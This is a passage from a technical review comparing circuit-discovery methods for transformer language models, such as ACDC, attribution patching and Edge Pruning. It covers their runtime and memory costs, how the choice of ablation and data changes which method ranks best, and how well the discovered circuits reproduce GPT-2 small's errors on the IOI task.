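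The table covers a single circuit. To find circuits of ten sizes, EAP only has to cut its ranking in ten places, but Edge Pruning has to train ten masks, which takes 4.8 million units. Searching for a good penalty also multiplies the amount of training. On MIB, UGS needed a full training run for each of the six values of λ tried. ACDC normally needs a new run for every threshold, but Geng and colleagues used less compute to get a circuit of a chosen size by recording the order in which ACDC deleted edges and cutting the sequence off at that size.

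### Measured times on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on 30-template IOI, using one H100 GPU for every run:

| Training examples | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18,783 s (5.2 hours) | 21 s | 2,756 s (46 minutes) |
| 400 | 40,759 s (11.3 hours) | 43 s | 2,931 s (49 minutes) |
| 100,000 | not run | 12,260 s (3.4 hours) | 3,042 s (51 minutes) |

ACDC's running time roughly doubles when the examples double. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take about four months. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps at 3,000. In those steps, training uses each of 200 examples hundreds of times, or 96,000 of 100,000 examples once.

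Edge Pruning was faster than ACDC at the two dataset sizes where both were tested. ACDC took about 94 seconds per example, so by extrapolation it would be faster only with fewer than about 30 examples.

In the table, EAP is about 130 times as fast as Edge Pruning with 200 examples, but takes four times as long with 100,000. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that Edge Pruning is the fastest method at that scale. This is true of the programs they ran, but probably not of the methods themselves. EAP needs less computation per sentence than an Edge Pruning training step does, yet it processed about 8 sentences per second while Edge Pruning processed about 32, so the EAP program was probably using the GPU inefficiently.

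*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reports that EAP took 4 seconds on IOI with 200 training examples, also on an H100. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take about 2,000 seconds, less than Edge Pruning's 3,042. EAP's circuits on this task didn't improve with more data, so there is also little reason to use that many examples.

### Small models and short time limits

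On small models, ACDC can take less compute than training a mask. By the count above, ACDC and Edge Pruning would need about the same compute on a graph of 2,400 edges with 200 examples. The InterpBench transformers have far fewer edges. A two-layer model with four heads per layer has 110, so ACDC needs 110 forward passes over the data for each threshold. Gupta and colleagues trained a subnetwork probing mask for 3,000 epochs at each penalty. They report that subnetwork probing took the most compute of the methods they tested and describe its results as underwhelming. ACDC used less compute and was more accurate there, but its compute use doesn't stay low on GPT-2 small.

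Training a mask for fewer steps can make it much faster to learn. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge SP on the same 100 prompts, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. They trained edge SP for only 300 updates, and all 120 of its runs finished in time, with 30 random seeds on each of four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than.

Such short training may put the mask at a disadvantage. Geng and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, which moves each parameter by roughly 0.01 per update at most, so a mask parameter can move by about 3 in 300 updates, and only if its gradient keeps the same sign. Edge Pruning uses a learning rate of 0.8 and ten times as many steps. But a 30-minute limit could also be too short for ACDC, which would need over two and a half hours for 100 prompts at the speed Bhaskar and colleagues measured.

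*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cuts ACDC's running time by up to 80% and its memory use by up to 30%. Computers usually store each number in a model as 32 bits, and 8-bit numbers are faster to process. But converting the whole model to 8 bits ruins ACDC's results, because the smallest step in the 8-bit format is 1/64 and the effect of removing an edge is often smaller than that. PAHQ keeps 32-bit precision only for the attention head whose edge ACDC is testing. The GPU loads the 32-bit weights for that head while it computes the other heads at 8 bits.

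On an H20 GPU, they report 22 minutes and 5 GB of memory for this version of ACDC, compared with about 3.5 hours and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. That reverses the order in Bhaskar and colleagues' table. The H20 is much slower than the H100, which could explain why Edge Pruning took over four times as long as it did for Bhaskar and colleagues. However, an 80% cut to ACDC's 5.2 hours on the H100 would still leave about an hour, compared with 46 minutes for Edge Pruning. A smaller data set or easier settings therefore probably contributed to the 22-minute time, along with the faster arithmetic. With enough examples, Edge Pruning would be faster again, since its running time barely depends on the number of examples.

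### Why edge masks need so much memory

With a mask on every edge, components can no longer share an input. Suppose two early heads output 3 and 5 on the original sentence, and 1 and 2 on the altered one. A later head that keeps both edges receives 3 + 5 = 8. Another head in the same layer keeps only the first edge and receives 3 + 2 = 5, and a third keeps neither and receives 1 + 2 = 3. In an ordinary run, all three would receive 8, and the GPU would need to store it only once. During mask training, the GPU has to store all three inputs until the backward pass has used them.

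Memory use depends on the number of readers, meaning inputs that need their own mixture. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 36 head inputs and one MLP input, so the model has 37 × 12 = 444 readers, or 445 with the logits. Without masks, the heads in a layer share one input and the MLP has another, so the whole model has only 25 different inputs.

The same count works for larger models. The last column multiplies the readers by the length of the vector that each one receives.

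| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Readers | Edges | Numbers to store per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 445 | 32,491 | 0.34 million |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 24 | 14 | 1,033 | 179,749 | 0.93 million |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 26 | 8 | 651 | 74,218 | 1.50 million |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 32 | 32 | 3,105 | 1,592,881 | 12.7 million |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 | 40 | 4,841 | 3,877,661 | 24.8 million |

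(Bhaskar and colleagues' table has 3,872,820 edges for CodeLlama-13B, which is exactly the total without the edges from the embedding. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama, several heads share the same keys and values. Counting each shared key or value once would halve Llama's readers and edges.)

In Edge Pruning's usual batch of 32 sentences, each padded to 64 tokens, the readers' inputs in GPT-2 small take up 2.8 GB at 32 bits per number, while the 25 shared inputs of an ordinary run would take 0.16 GB. The inputs to Llama's readers would take 52 GB for the same batch, even at 16 bits per number. These figures include only one copy of each input. Training also stores normalised versions of the inputs, attention patterns and the list of earlier outputs, so the real total is several times higher.

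### Masks on nodes

A node mask avoids this cost because it changes a component's output before adding it to the residual stream. All later components then read the same stream, as usual. Haider and colleagues report these times and peak memory figures for GPT-2 small:

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 s | 6.3 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 s | 17.6 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB |
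| EAP | 21 s | 72.8 GB |

The node pruning method uses 55,465 mask parameters because it covers single neurons as well as heads and blocks. Edge Pruning has fewer masks but needs over five times as much memory, which fits the explanation that most of the memory goes to the separate inputs rather than the masks.

Haider and colleagues say their method uses 3 to 11 times less memory than earlier ones. The factor of 11 comes from an unfair comparison with EAP, in which they loaded the whole data set as one batch. EAP averages its scores over examples, so it could process 20 sentences at a time and add up the results with a fraction of the memory. The factor of about five against Edge Pruning is more meaningful, since both methods train on batches of 32.

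The times are less certain. The figures for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues published for 200 examples, so Haider and colleagues probably copied them. Those runs used an H100, while node pruning ran on an A100, an older and slower GPU. This difference favours Edge Pruning, so node pruning's speed advantage should be real. On IOI, node pruning trains for about 3,500 steps (500 epochs of 200 examples in batches of 32), slightly more than Edge Pruning's 3,000, but each step takes about 0.1 seconds instead of 0.9.

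Node pruning also fits an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single 40 GB GPU, but its circuits in GPT-2 small diverged more from the model than Edge Pruning's did. It can also serve as a first stage before pruning edges. After removing most of the nodes for IOI, Haider and colleagues needed only 1.3 GB more memory to prune edges among the remaining nodes.

### Thirteen billion parameters on a cluster, two billion on one GPU

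Bhaskar and colleagues present Edge Pruning as scaling to 13 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues found that UGS doesn't fit on an 80 GB GPU for their larger models, which start at 2 billion parameters, even with a batch size of 1. The contrast seems odd because both methods put a mask on every edge and need a separate input for every reader.

Each CodeLlama-13B run used 32 H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 2,560 GB in total, plus 600 GB of system RAM. Finding one circuit took around 35 hours, or about 1,120 GPU-hours. The two circuits together account for almost half of the 5,000 GPU-hours that Bhaskar and colleagues estimate for their whole project.

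Like Mueller and colleagues, they reduced the batch size to 1. They also economised in ways that MIB's description of UGS doesn't mention:

- They divided the model's weights among the GPUs, so that no GPU had to hold all of them.
- They stored numbers at 16 bits instead of 32.
- They used gradient checkpointing, which discards many intermediate values and recomputes them during the backward pass. This saves memory but takes more time.
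- They used prompts of at most 64 or 72 tokens.

UGS ran on Qwen but not on Gemma, even though Qwen has more than twice as many edges, so the number of edges doesn't explain the failure. Gemma's vectors are longer, so its readers need 1.6 times as much memory per token, and its weights also take up more memory.

Even so, a batch size of 1 should leave some room on an 80 GB GPU. For one 64-token prompt at 32 bits, the inputs to Gemma's readers take about 0.4 GB. In GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning's total memory use was about 12 times the size of the readers' inputs. The same ratio would give Gemma about 5 GB, plus about 10 GB for the weights. But UGS normally repeats each input 12 times with different random masks, and Mueller and colleagues left most of its settings at their defaults. If they kept the 12 repeats, a batch of one input would need about 65 GB, and a somewhat longer prompt would exceed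 80 GB. They don't say whether they reduced the repeats, so this is only a possible explanation.

UGS's missing scores may be due more to running one program on one GPU than to a limit of the method. UGS would probably run on much larger models with the cluster and resource-saving measures that Bhaskar and colleagues used, and Edge Pruning with its usual GPT-2 settings would probably run out of memory on one GPU. Still, a researcher with only one GPU can use attribution patching on an 8-billion-parameter model on MIB, but apparently can't use the available edge-mask programs at that size.

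Exact ablation is missing from the same models for a different reason. Mueller and colleagues left out methods that took more than a week, a limit they call arbitrary and don't apply to other people's submissions. Ablating each of Llama's 1.6 million edges once within a week would require 2.6 forward passes per second without a break, for only one batch of examples. ACDC would face the same problem. A full search of CodeLlama-13B on one batch would take four and a half days even at ten passes per second.

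### Filtering edges with EAP first

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested combining the speed of EAP with the faithfulness of Edge Pruning. The hybrid framework of October 2025 does this by running Edge Pruning only on the edges that pass an EAP filter. It also derives the masks' starting values from the EAP scores instead of starting from a uniform mask.

The test used the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with 200 training examples and one H100 GPU. All three circuits leave out about 94% of the edges. The last column gives the paper's accuracy score, which measures agreement with the circuit found by hand.

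| Method | Time | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | not reported | 3.13 | 0.698 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 0.190 | 3.48 | 0.772 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 s | 0.188 | 3.42 | 0.759 |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and finds a circuit of about the same quality. The differences in KL divergence and logit difference are too small to matter, especially as the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. But 94% sparsity leaves about 1,950 edges, and EAP alone already gets a fairly good logit difference at that size. Edge Pruning's advantage over EAP is greatest for much smaller circuits, where the filter's mistakes could matter more.

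It isn't clear where the saved time comes from. The paper reports using Bhaskar and colleagues' settings, which would mean 3,000 steps, so each step may have taken less time or training may have stopped earlier. It gives no memory figures. Discarding edges saves little memory if most readers keep at least one masked edge, because each of those readers still needs its own input. The filter would have to remove whole readers to help much with larger models. The paper suggests that the hybrid could make such models practical, but reports tests only on GPT-2 small.

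The main risk is that Edge Pruning can't restore an edge that the filter has removed. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads stop the Name Mover Heads from copying the repeated name. They work with other heads, and EAP gives them low scores. When EAP alone was used to find a small circuit, some of them were lost. The hybrid kept the four that the paper checked, because its filter removed fewer edges and Edge Pruning made the final selection.

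Two edges that back each other up are at even greater risk, because EAP can score both at zero, and even a lenient filter may then discard them. The paper used a very low threshold to protect edges that matter only in combination, but didn't tune it, so nobody knows how many edges the filter could remove before the circuit gets worse.

Using attribution scores only as starting values is safer, because training can still raise the mask of an edge that started too low. Mondorf and colleagues did this when they warm-started Edge Pruning on MIB. The shorter training should save more time than the filter did, though they still had to run EAP-IG first and search for good settings.

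## How ablation, data and granularity change the ranking

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they test circuits rather than how they find them. Several experiments keep the circuit or the method fixed and change only the test. Few of these include a learned mask, so most of the evidence about masks is indirect.

### One circuit under several tests

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) took three circuits from earlier work and measured their faithfulness in different ways. Any such measurement involves six choices:

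- how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what replacement value to use
- whether the circuit includes a component at every token position or only at some
- whether to remove information from a run on the original input or restore it in a run on the altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

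They surveyed seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues reported that the hand-found IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They ablated nodes, replaced activations with averages, and kept each head only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues changed these choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and the median rose well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions. The score fell when they ignored token positions or used activations from altered sentences instead of averages, and it rose when they computed the averages from more sentences.

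A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On IOI, taking percentages first gave much higher scores and produced outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably from sentences on which the full model hardly prefers either name.

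The other two circuits were just as sensitive to the replacement value. Under edge ablation, the Docstring circuit did much better with averages than with activations from altered inputs. The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything is ablated, averages reduce the model's accuracy to chance, about a third. Activations from altered inputs reduce it to 0%, because the altered input always names an athlete from a different sport and so pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

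Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of sentences is undefined until the ablation and metric are specified. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the model's decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only choose between names. Their evidence comes from the two Tracr programs, where recovery depended on whether the reference circuit matched the ablation. When it did, and subnetwork probing masked edges instead of nodes, subnetwork probing did as well as ACDC, eliminating ACDC's earlier lead on these programs.

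### Searching and testing with the same ablation

In a controlled version of this problem, MIB (Mueller et al.) ran EAP with counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation, then scored all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation. The last row of the table gives the AUROC on the small IOI transformer, a score that needs no ablation.

| Test | EAP, counterfactual | EAP, mean | EAP, optimal |
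|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, GPT-2 IOI | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| CMD, Qwen IOI | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| CMD, Qwen MCQA | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CPR, GPT-2 IOI | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| CPR, Qwen IOI | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CPR, Qwen MCQA | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AUROC, small IOI transformer | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP, both forms of EAP-IG and UGS all have a CMD of 0.03 when they search with counterfactual activations. Switching EAP to another ablation raises its CMD by at least 0.26, so the choice of ablation matters far more there than the choice of method. Counterfactual EAP also has a lower CMD than mean EAP on all eleven task-model pairs, though on some the gap is only 0.02 or 0.03.

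Suppose a head's output is 4 on both the original and the altered sentence, but averages 0 over the dataset. Mean ablation changes the output from 4 to 0, so EAP may rank the head's edges highly. In a counterfactual test, the replacement is also 4, so keeping those edges has no effect and leaves less room in the circuit for useful ones.

Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual circuits to do better because the search for them resembles the test and isolates the exact difference between the paired inputs. The resemblance seems to matter, since counterfactual EAP has the lowest of the three scores in the AUROC row, where the test uses no ablation. However, a gap of 0.05 on one model is weak evidence.

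Li and Janson compared how different ablations rank individual heads and MLPs on IOI. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Nevertheless, optimal ablation didn't transfer better than mean ablation to a counterfactual test on IOI in GPT-2 small. This could be because MIB ranks edges by a gradient estimate and uses different altered sentences.

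Li and Janson also call counterfactual ablation a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the original sentence. The altered sentence usually has the same template, so ablated edges can still carry information about the original. A circuit that relies on this information could fail when the replacement changes. Zeros, averages and learned constants contain no information about the individual sentence.

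Any method can benefit from a test that uses its own ablation, but a mask may benefit more because training adapts it to that ablation over thousands of steps. Li and Janson's comparison under optimal ablation favours UGS for this reason. Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small is fairer in this respect because all three methods used counterfactual activations. Zhang and colleagues' tests of Edge Pruning show that a mask's near-perfect score does not always hold under other ablations. Nobody seems to have repeated MIB's contrast using a mask, so how much masks benefit is unknown.

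### Zeros and the training loss

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* does include masks under two kinds of ablation, although it doesn't compare the methods directly. It reports average circuit sizes and accuracies on IOI in GPT-2 small, where accuracy is how often the circuit prefers the right name:

| Method | Ablation | Objective | Edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | counterfactual | KL divergence | 353 | 90.8% |
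| Edge Pruning | counterfactual | KL divergence | 499 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning | counterfactual | cross-entropy | 320 | 98.7% |
| ACDC | zero | KL divergence | 2,195 | 87.5% |
| DiscoGP | zero | cross-entropy, with a completeness term | 987 | 99.95% |

ACDC used the same threshold in both of its rows but kept six times as many edges with zero ablation as with counterfactual activations. This fits Miller and colleagues' account of the task, in which counterfactual activations on the ablated edges still supply the sentence's general structure, while with zeros the circuit has to produce that structure itself.

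Under zero ablation, Edge Pruning's mask has fewer than half as many edges as ACDC's circuit and much higher accuracy. Under counterfactual ablation, the result depends on Edge Pruning's training loss. With KL divergence, its circuits are more accurate than ACDC's but also larger, so neither method is clearly better. With cross-entropy, which rewards only the right answer, its circuits are smaller and more accurate than ACDC's. The table shows ACDC at only one threshold, which isn't enough to rank the methods.

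The two Edge Pruning rows are a cleaner comparison, since the main change is the loss. The effect is larger on Docstring, where Edge Pruning kept 3,428 edges and reached 88.3% accuracy with the KL divergence, compared with 1,749 edges and 99.8% with cross-entropy. The KL loss keeps edges that help match the full distribution over next tokens, which would improve the score on a KL test but not on an accuracy test.

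### Small circuits under a different ablation

Changing the ablation method may damage small circuits most, because more of the model is ablated when the circuit is small. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further to make their circuits smaller, takes circuits found with counterfactual ablation and tests them under mean ablation. A Docstring circuit of size 64 in Gemma-3-1B and one of size 512 in Llama-3.2-3B both fell to an accuracy of 0, while one of size 512 in Llama-3.2-1B still had 0.92. Circuits in models without the extra training were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of edges was ablated, and those that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the graph.

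Learned masks have their main advantage at small circuit sizes. If Edge Pruning needs 260 edges and EAP-IG needs thousands, the Edge Pruning circuit depends on the replacement values of far more edges. If the two then perform differently under a new ablation, the difference could reflect their sizes as well as their choice of edges. Comparing them at equal size would separate the two effects.

Some evidence also suggests that a ranking depends less on the choice of replacement activations when it measures components while others are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Ablating one head at a time gave an area under the curve of 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with activations from randomly chosen prompts and positions, and 0.753 with averages. The paper's conditional ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all the replacements tested.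 A learned mask also measures edges while others are ablated, so it might share some of this stability, but finding backup heads is a different problem from finding a small faithful circuit.

### Different versions of the same task

The choice of sentences can matter as much as the ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* divides four tasks into 32 versions that differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. For example, one version of IOI has three people instead of two, and another uses single letters instead of names. The researchers found a circuit for each version with EAP-IG and tested it on related versions, keeping 5% of the edges and using counterfactual ablation. They did not include a mask-based method.

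In 43 of 136 pairs across three models, each circuit worked on the other's version of the task. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. GPT-2 small had seven IOI pairs, and in none of them did both circuits transfer. Many comparisons use IOI in this model, so results that two papers both report on "IOI" may concern circuits that do somewhat different things.

The largest reported drop in faithfulness came from a task in which the model has to say which object is in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

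Mixing tasks can hide these differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for an equal mixture of arithmetic and the box task had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. The circuit for arithmetic alone also scored 0.92 on arithmetic, but −0.17 on the box task. The mixed circuit mostly combined edges from the two separate circuits, so its high faithfulness didn't mean that the tasks share a mechanism. A circuit with 5% of Llama's edges has about 80,000 edges, which leaves plenty of room for two mechanisms, but a mask that kept only a few hundred would have much less.

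More varied data might also change the ranking of methods. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning had little advantage on IOI with one template but a large one with 30. EAP averages each edge's score over all the sentences, so an edge that scores 1 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest gets 0.1. It ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 on every sentence, even if the first edge is essential on that tenth. But a mask's loss is also an average over sentences, so training could drop the same edge. Transfer tests that include both kinds of method would show whether masks handle varied data better.

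*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and changes only how common the words are. In its main task, a Pythia model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency bands and on a mixture. They also ran EAP-IG, but no mask. The table gives the accuracy of circuits of the same size, tested on words from their own band and from the others:

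| Pythia model | ACDC, own band | ACDC, other bands | EAP-IG, own band | EAP-IG, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 160M | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 410M | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The data hardly affects the ranking here. ACDC leads by a wide margin in the larger models no matter which words the test uses. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover at least half of the model's accuracy.

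A circuit can still seem more general because it is larger. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found on common words had 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were also larger, with about 3.2% of the edges at the low end of the frequency range compared with 2.5% at the high end. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better.

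The choice of altered input can also change circuit size. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four ways of altering the input to a protein model and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than it affected the underlying mechanism. Edge counts are therefore hard to compare between papers that alter the input differently, even if the circuits do the same thing.

### Testing nodes instead of edges

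A circuit found edge by edge can still be tested at the level of nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares an edge-level test, which keeps only the circuit's edges, with a source-level test, which also keeps every other outgoing edge of any node where a circuit edge starts. If a circuit contains one edge from a head in layer 2 to a head in layer 5, the source-level test keeps all of the layer 2 head's connections to later components.

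The researchers applied both tests to the edges that ACDC had found for every one of the five sets of words. Accuracy was higher in the source-level test than in the edge-level test, by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where the edge-level accuracy was only 0.12. These shared edges are deliberately incomplete circuits. ACDC's complete circuits already score at least 0.88 at edge level in the four larger models, so a source-level test can raise their accuracy by at most 0.12 in those models.

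The source-level test therefore favors circuits that have the right nodes but lack some necessary edges, and it could hide a mask's advantage in choosing edges. A node mask that keeps all outgoing edges has no such advantage to lose, because it doesn't choose between them. Counting only the selected edges while keeping all the outgoing ones would also make a circuit look smaller than the graph that produced its score.

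Finer ablation doesn't always lower the score. Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness on IOI when they ablated edges instead of nodes, possibly because the extra connections in a node-level circuit can work against the right answer and lower the logit difference. On the copying task, the extra connections mostly seem to be ones that the incomplete circuit was missing.

### Set-ups of the main comparisons

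The studies on language models and Tracr programs that include masks differ in most of these choices:

| Study | Ablation in the test | What the masks cover | Metric | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | counterfactual or zero | nodes | AUROC against a reference circuit | many sizes |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, Tracr | zero | edges, with extra node masks | match with the compiled circuit | one circuit per program |
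| Bhaskar and colleagues, GPT-2 small | counterfactual | edges, with extra node masks | KL divergence and task scores | many sizes |
| Li and Janson | mean, random-input, counterfactual or optimal | edges | KL divergence | many sizes |
| Mueller and colleagues | counterfactual | edges | CMD and CPR | ten sizes, 0.1% to 100% of edges |
| Mondorf and colleagues | counterfactual | edges, starting from EAP-IG scores | CMD and CPR | ten sizes, 0.1% to 100% of edges |
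| Zhang and colleagues | counterfactual, mean and optimal | edges | faithfulness from the logit difference | smallest tested circuit to reach 0.85 |
| *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | counterfactual or zero, depending on the method | edges | accuracy | about 1% to 7% of edges on IOI |

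## Reproducing the model's errors, and agreement between runs

GPT-2 small occasionally gives the wrong name on IOI. A circuit that explains how the model chooses a name should make the same mistakes, but the usual scores hardly test for this. Zhang and colleagues found only 884 errors in 100,000 test sentences. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

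The circuit's agreement with the model was measured separately on sentences the model gets right (correct agreement) and sentences it gets wrong (error agreement). For each sentence, the answer is whichever of the two names has the higher logit, and agreement is how often the circuit and the model give the same answer. Suppose the model gets 990 sentences right and 10 wrong, and the circuit gives the same answer on 980 of the first group and 2 of the second. Correct agreement is then 99% and error agreement is 20%, although overall agreement is 98.2%.

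The circuits come from Zhang and colleagues' faithfulness comparison. In that comparison, the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits had to reach 0.85 on validation data, and the ACDC circuit was a fixed reference. All three methods searched with the KL divergence, and the Edge Pruning figures are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Edges | Ablation | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
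|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 | counterfactual | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 | optimal | 0.971 | 99.2% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 | mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC | 402 | counterfactual | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| ACDC | 402 | optimal | 0.869 | 99.7% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 | mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
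| EAP-IG | 6,498 | counterfactual | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 | optimal | 0.985 | 99.8% | 44.0% |

Edge Pruning reaches the threshold with about 24 times fewer edges than EAP-IG. Its circuits are almost perfectly faithful under counterfactual ablation, but they reproduce only 17.6% of the model's mistakes. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of them. The circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right name even when the model doesn't.

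### Circuit size or search method

The table can't show whether Edge Pruning fails to reproduce errors the model makes because it is a mask-based method or because its circuits are so small. Zhang and colleagues trained masks at 22 sparsity targets, including 0.8, which would leave about as many edges as EAP-IG's circuit has. But they report error agreement only for the smallest masks that passed the threshold, so there is no comparison at equal size.

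ACDC's circuit is the closest in size to Edge Pruning's. It reproduces more of the model's errors than Edge Pruning's circuit under counterfactual ablation, fewer under optimal ablation, and about the same number under mean ablation. So there is little sign that learned masks reproduce fewer errors than greedy search at this size.

The Docstring results suggest that size matters, because they include two ACDC circuits. The model gets 35% of these prompts wrong, and there are 14 possible answers. The table gives error agreement:

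| Circuit | Edges | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, higher threshold | 52 | 37.2% | 42.0% | 39.1% |
| ACDC, lower threshold | 129 | 53.3% | 56.3% | 41.5% |
| EAP-IG | 500 | 69.4% | 66.3% | 60.0% |

When the search method is the same, the larger circuit reproduces more of the model's errors under all three ablations. Edge Pruning is missing from this comparison because its code doesn't support models without MLPs.

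How well a circuit reproduces the model's errors also depends on which components it includes. Zhang and colleagues added 63 head-position pairs to the hand-found IOI circuit, which keeps each head only at certain token positions. They searched for additions that would recover errors without losing correct answers. On 26,000 new sentences, error agreement under mean ablation rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions with a matching structure also raised error agreement, but only to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%.

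The additions also show that the original circuit left out the influence of the object being given. In one sentence, Courtney gives Sara a bone, and the model wrongly continues "Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". Some of the added heads read the object, here "bone", which changes how strongly the S-Inhibition Heads stop the repeated name from being copied. Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read with the corresponding information for "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences whose errors the extension had reproduced. The object does not affect who should receive it, so a search for the parts that solve the task can easily discard this influence.

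### Narrow margins and rare errors

Errors could be hard to reproduce simply because the model's margin on them is small. If the model prefers the wrong name by only 0.2 logits, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. They found a match for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. The gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors shrank but remained positive for every IOI circuit and ablation.

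Their matched figures also make it possible to ask whether a circuit distinguishes the model's errors from its other close calls. On IOI, disagreeing with a correct answer and agreeing with an error both mean giving the repeated name. This table, which is a rearrangement of their results, shows how often each circuit does so:

| Method | Ablation | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
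| Edge Pruning | mean | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| Edge Pruning | counterfactual | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| Edge Pruning | optimal | 7.3% | 15.4% |
| ACDC | mean | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| ACDC | counterfactual | 19.1% | 24.1% |
| ACDC | optimal | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| EAP-IG | mean | 18.1% | 42.4% |
| EAP-IG | counterfactual | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| EAP-IG | optimal | 7.7% | 45.8% |

Under counterfactual ablation, Edge Pruning's circuits give the repeated name almost as often when the model is right as when it is wrong, so the few errors they reproduce could be mostly accidental. EAP-IG's circuit gives the repeated name at least about twice as often when the model is wrong as when it is right, so it has kept some of what causes the mistakes.

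Another possible cause is that errors are rare in the training data. The model got only 135 of the 13,000 sentences used to find the circuits wrong, so only about 28% of batches of 32 contain an error. Matching the model on those sentences does lower the KL divergence, but an edge that matters on only 1% of sentences has little effect on the average. Removing that edge therefore reduces the sparsity penalty more than it increases the divergence.

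Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with ACDC. When they gave errors half the total weight in the KL divergence, error agreement under mean ablation rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the natural error rate, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 24 more of the model's errors in every 10,000 sentences, but about 760 fewer of its correct answers. Searching with 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement. The same reweighting would be simple to apply to a mask's training loss, but they didn't try it.

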